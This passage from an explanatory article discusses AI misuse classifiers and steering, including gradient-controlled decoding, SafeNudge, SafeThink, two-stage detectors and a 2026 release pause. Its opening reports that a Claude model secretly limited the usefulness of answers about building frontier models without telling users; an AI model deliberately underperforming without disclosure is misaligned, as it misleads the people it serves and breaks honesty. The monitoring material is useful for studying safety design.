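Fable 5 also launched with restrictions that users could not see. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation of them. For requests about building frontier language models, such as designing training systems or AI chips, the company limited how useful Claude's answers were without telling the user or switching models. It listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, retraining a small number of weights, and using steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.

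These measures were meant to avoid helping competitors, not to reduce toxic text, but a false alarm has the same effect in both cases. Ready, who trains small search and recommendation models for a travel app, objects that a developer who gets bad advice can't tell whether the model was confused, the problem had no solution, or a hidden restriction had taken effect. Ready cites Anthropic's estimate that the measures affect 0.03 percent of developers, but doubts the share will stay that low as more ordinary software companies train their own models.

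The analysis firm SemiAnalysis and others called the measures "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologised two days after the launch, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). The visible handovers had also annoyed users, but the hidden measures gave them a reason to distrust every poor answer, including the many that no restriction had affected.

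### Steering only after an alarm

Some research designs combine a threshold with steering, so the program changes the text only when the detector raises an alarm. These designs differ in when the alarm can come and in what the program does next.

Gradient-controlled decoding checks the prompt before the base model writes anything. It computes how the model's weights would have to change to make an answer more likely to open with a word of agreement, such as "Sure", or of refusal, such as "Sorry". It uses these gradients to judge whether the prompt is harmful. If it raises an alarm, the program writes the first words of a refusal and lets the base model continue. This sets only the opening, so the rest of the answer still depends on the base model. The method treats a harmless prompt that sets off the alarm much as a system that refuses outright would.

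SafeNudge acts later, while the base model is writing. When its detector flags the partial answer, SafeNudge inserts a short piece of text to nudge the model toward a safe reply before generation continues. SafeThink, a 2026 method, does the same for models that write out their reasoning. It scores each reasoning step as it appears and, if an early one looks unsafe, adds a phrase such as "Wait, think safely". An early correction is most likely to work because the model has not yet built an argument or a plan on the unsafe step.

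With all three, an answer that sets off no alarm is what the base model would have written. Ordinary tasks therefore suffer only from false alarms and the time the detector takes, and the steering strength affects only answers that set off an alarm. A false alarm also does less harm when it triggers a nudge, such as a reminder to be safe, than when it triggers a refusal. A model that gets the reminder halfway through explaining a boxing match can still finish the explanation.

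The drawback is that the nudge may not make a harmful answer safe. Suppose the detector checks 10,000 harmless answers and 100 harmful ones, and flags 1 percent of the harmless ones and 95 percent of the harmful ones. Suppose also that after a nudge, the base model still gives a useful answer in 80 percent of the false alarms and switches to a safe one in 80 percent of the true alarms.

| Action on alarm | Harmless answers lost | Harmful answers that get through |
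|---|---|---|
| Stop | 100 | 5 |
| Nudge | 20 | 24 |

Nudging saves 80 harmless answers and lets through 19 more harmful ones. It is the better choice only if a harmful answer does less than about four times as much damage as losing a harmless one. That could be true of mild rudeness, but not of instructions for a weapon. The success rates also depend on the base model, because a nudge relies on existing safety training and may have no effect on a model without it.

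An operator can combine nudging and stopping by nudging the model at the first alarm and stopping it at the second. If the detector flags 15 of the 19 answers that stayed harmful after the nudge, only 9 harmful answers get through in total. Some harmless answers would also set off the second alarm, especially if the first was caused by the answer's subject rather than a stray phrase.

### What other developers disclose

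Anthropic has kept the two-stage design in later models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a probe that screens every request to Claude Opus 5 and passes those it flags to the second stage. Flagged cybersecurity exchanges are sent to Opus 4.8, but this happens less often than with Fable 5.

OpenAI has described a similar arrangement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* summarises it as a fast classifier that checks whether conversations concern a high-risk subject such as biology, and sends only those that do to a detector that uses more compute. The first stage is coarse, since it puts a school question about cells in the same class as one about growing a pathogen. That does little harm as long as the second stage makes the decision, but the second stage has to judge every biology question, while Anthropic's probe is meant to pick out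 only the suspicious ones.

Neither description involves changing token probabilities. Anthropic lists feeding the classifiers' signals into response generation as a direction for future research, so its January 2026 system evidently did not do this. Some companies may still steer continuously, since developers publish only part of how their products work. The restrictions on Fable 5, which became known because Anthropic documented them, show that a company can steer a public model in ways its users can't detect.

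### The release pause of November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the reason: the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports a separate delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model.

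In the passage on the release pause, Amodei doesn't say whether the classifiers missed too much, blocked too much or failed on a particular subject, and he gives no figure for the standard they have to meet. It is also unclear whether the problem lies in the weapons classifiers, the cybersecurity classifiers or both.

The reference to more capable models does suggest why a detector that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. The expected damage from misuse is roughly

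number of harmful requests × miss rate × damage per harmful answer

If a new model's harmful answers could do ten times as much damage, the detector's miss rate has to fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the total damage the same. An operator can lower the detector's threshold and accept more false alarms, as Anthropic did with the wide margin on Fable 5, or withhold the model until the detector improves.
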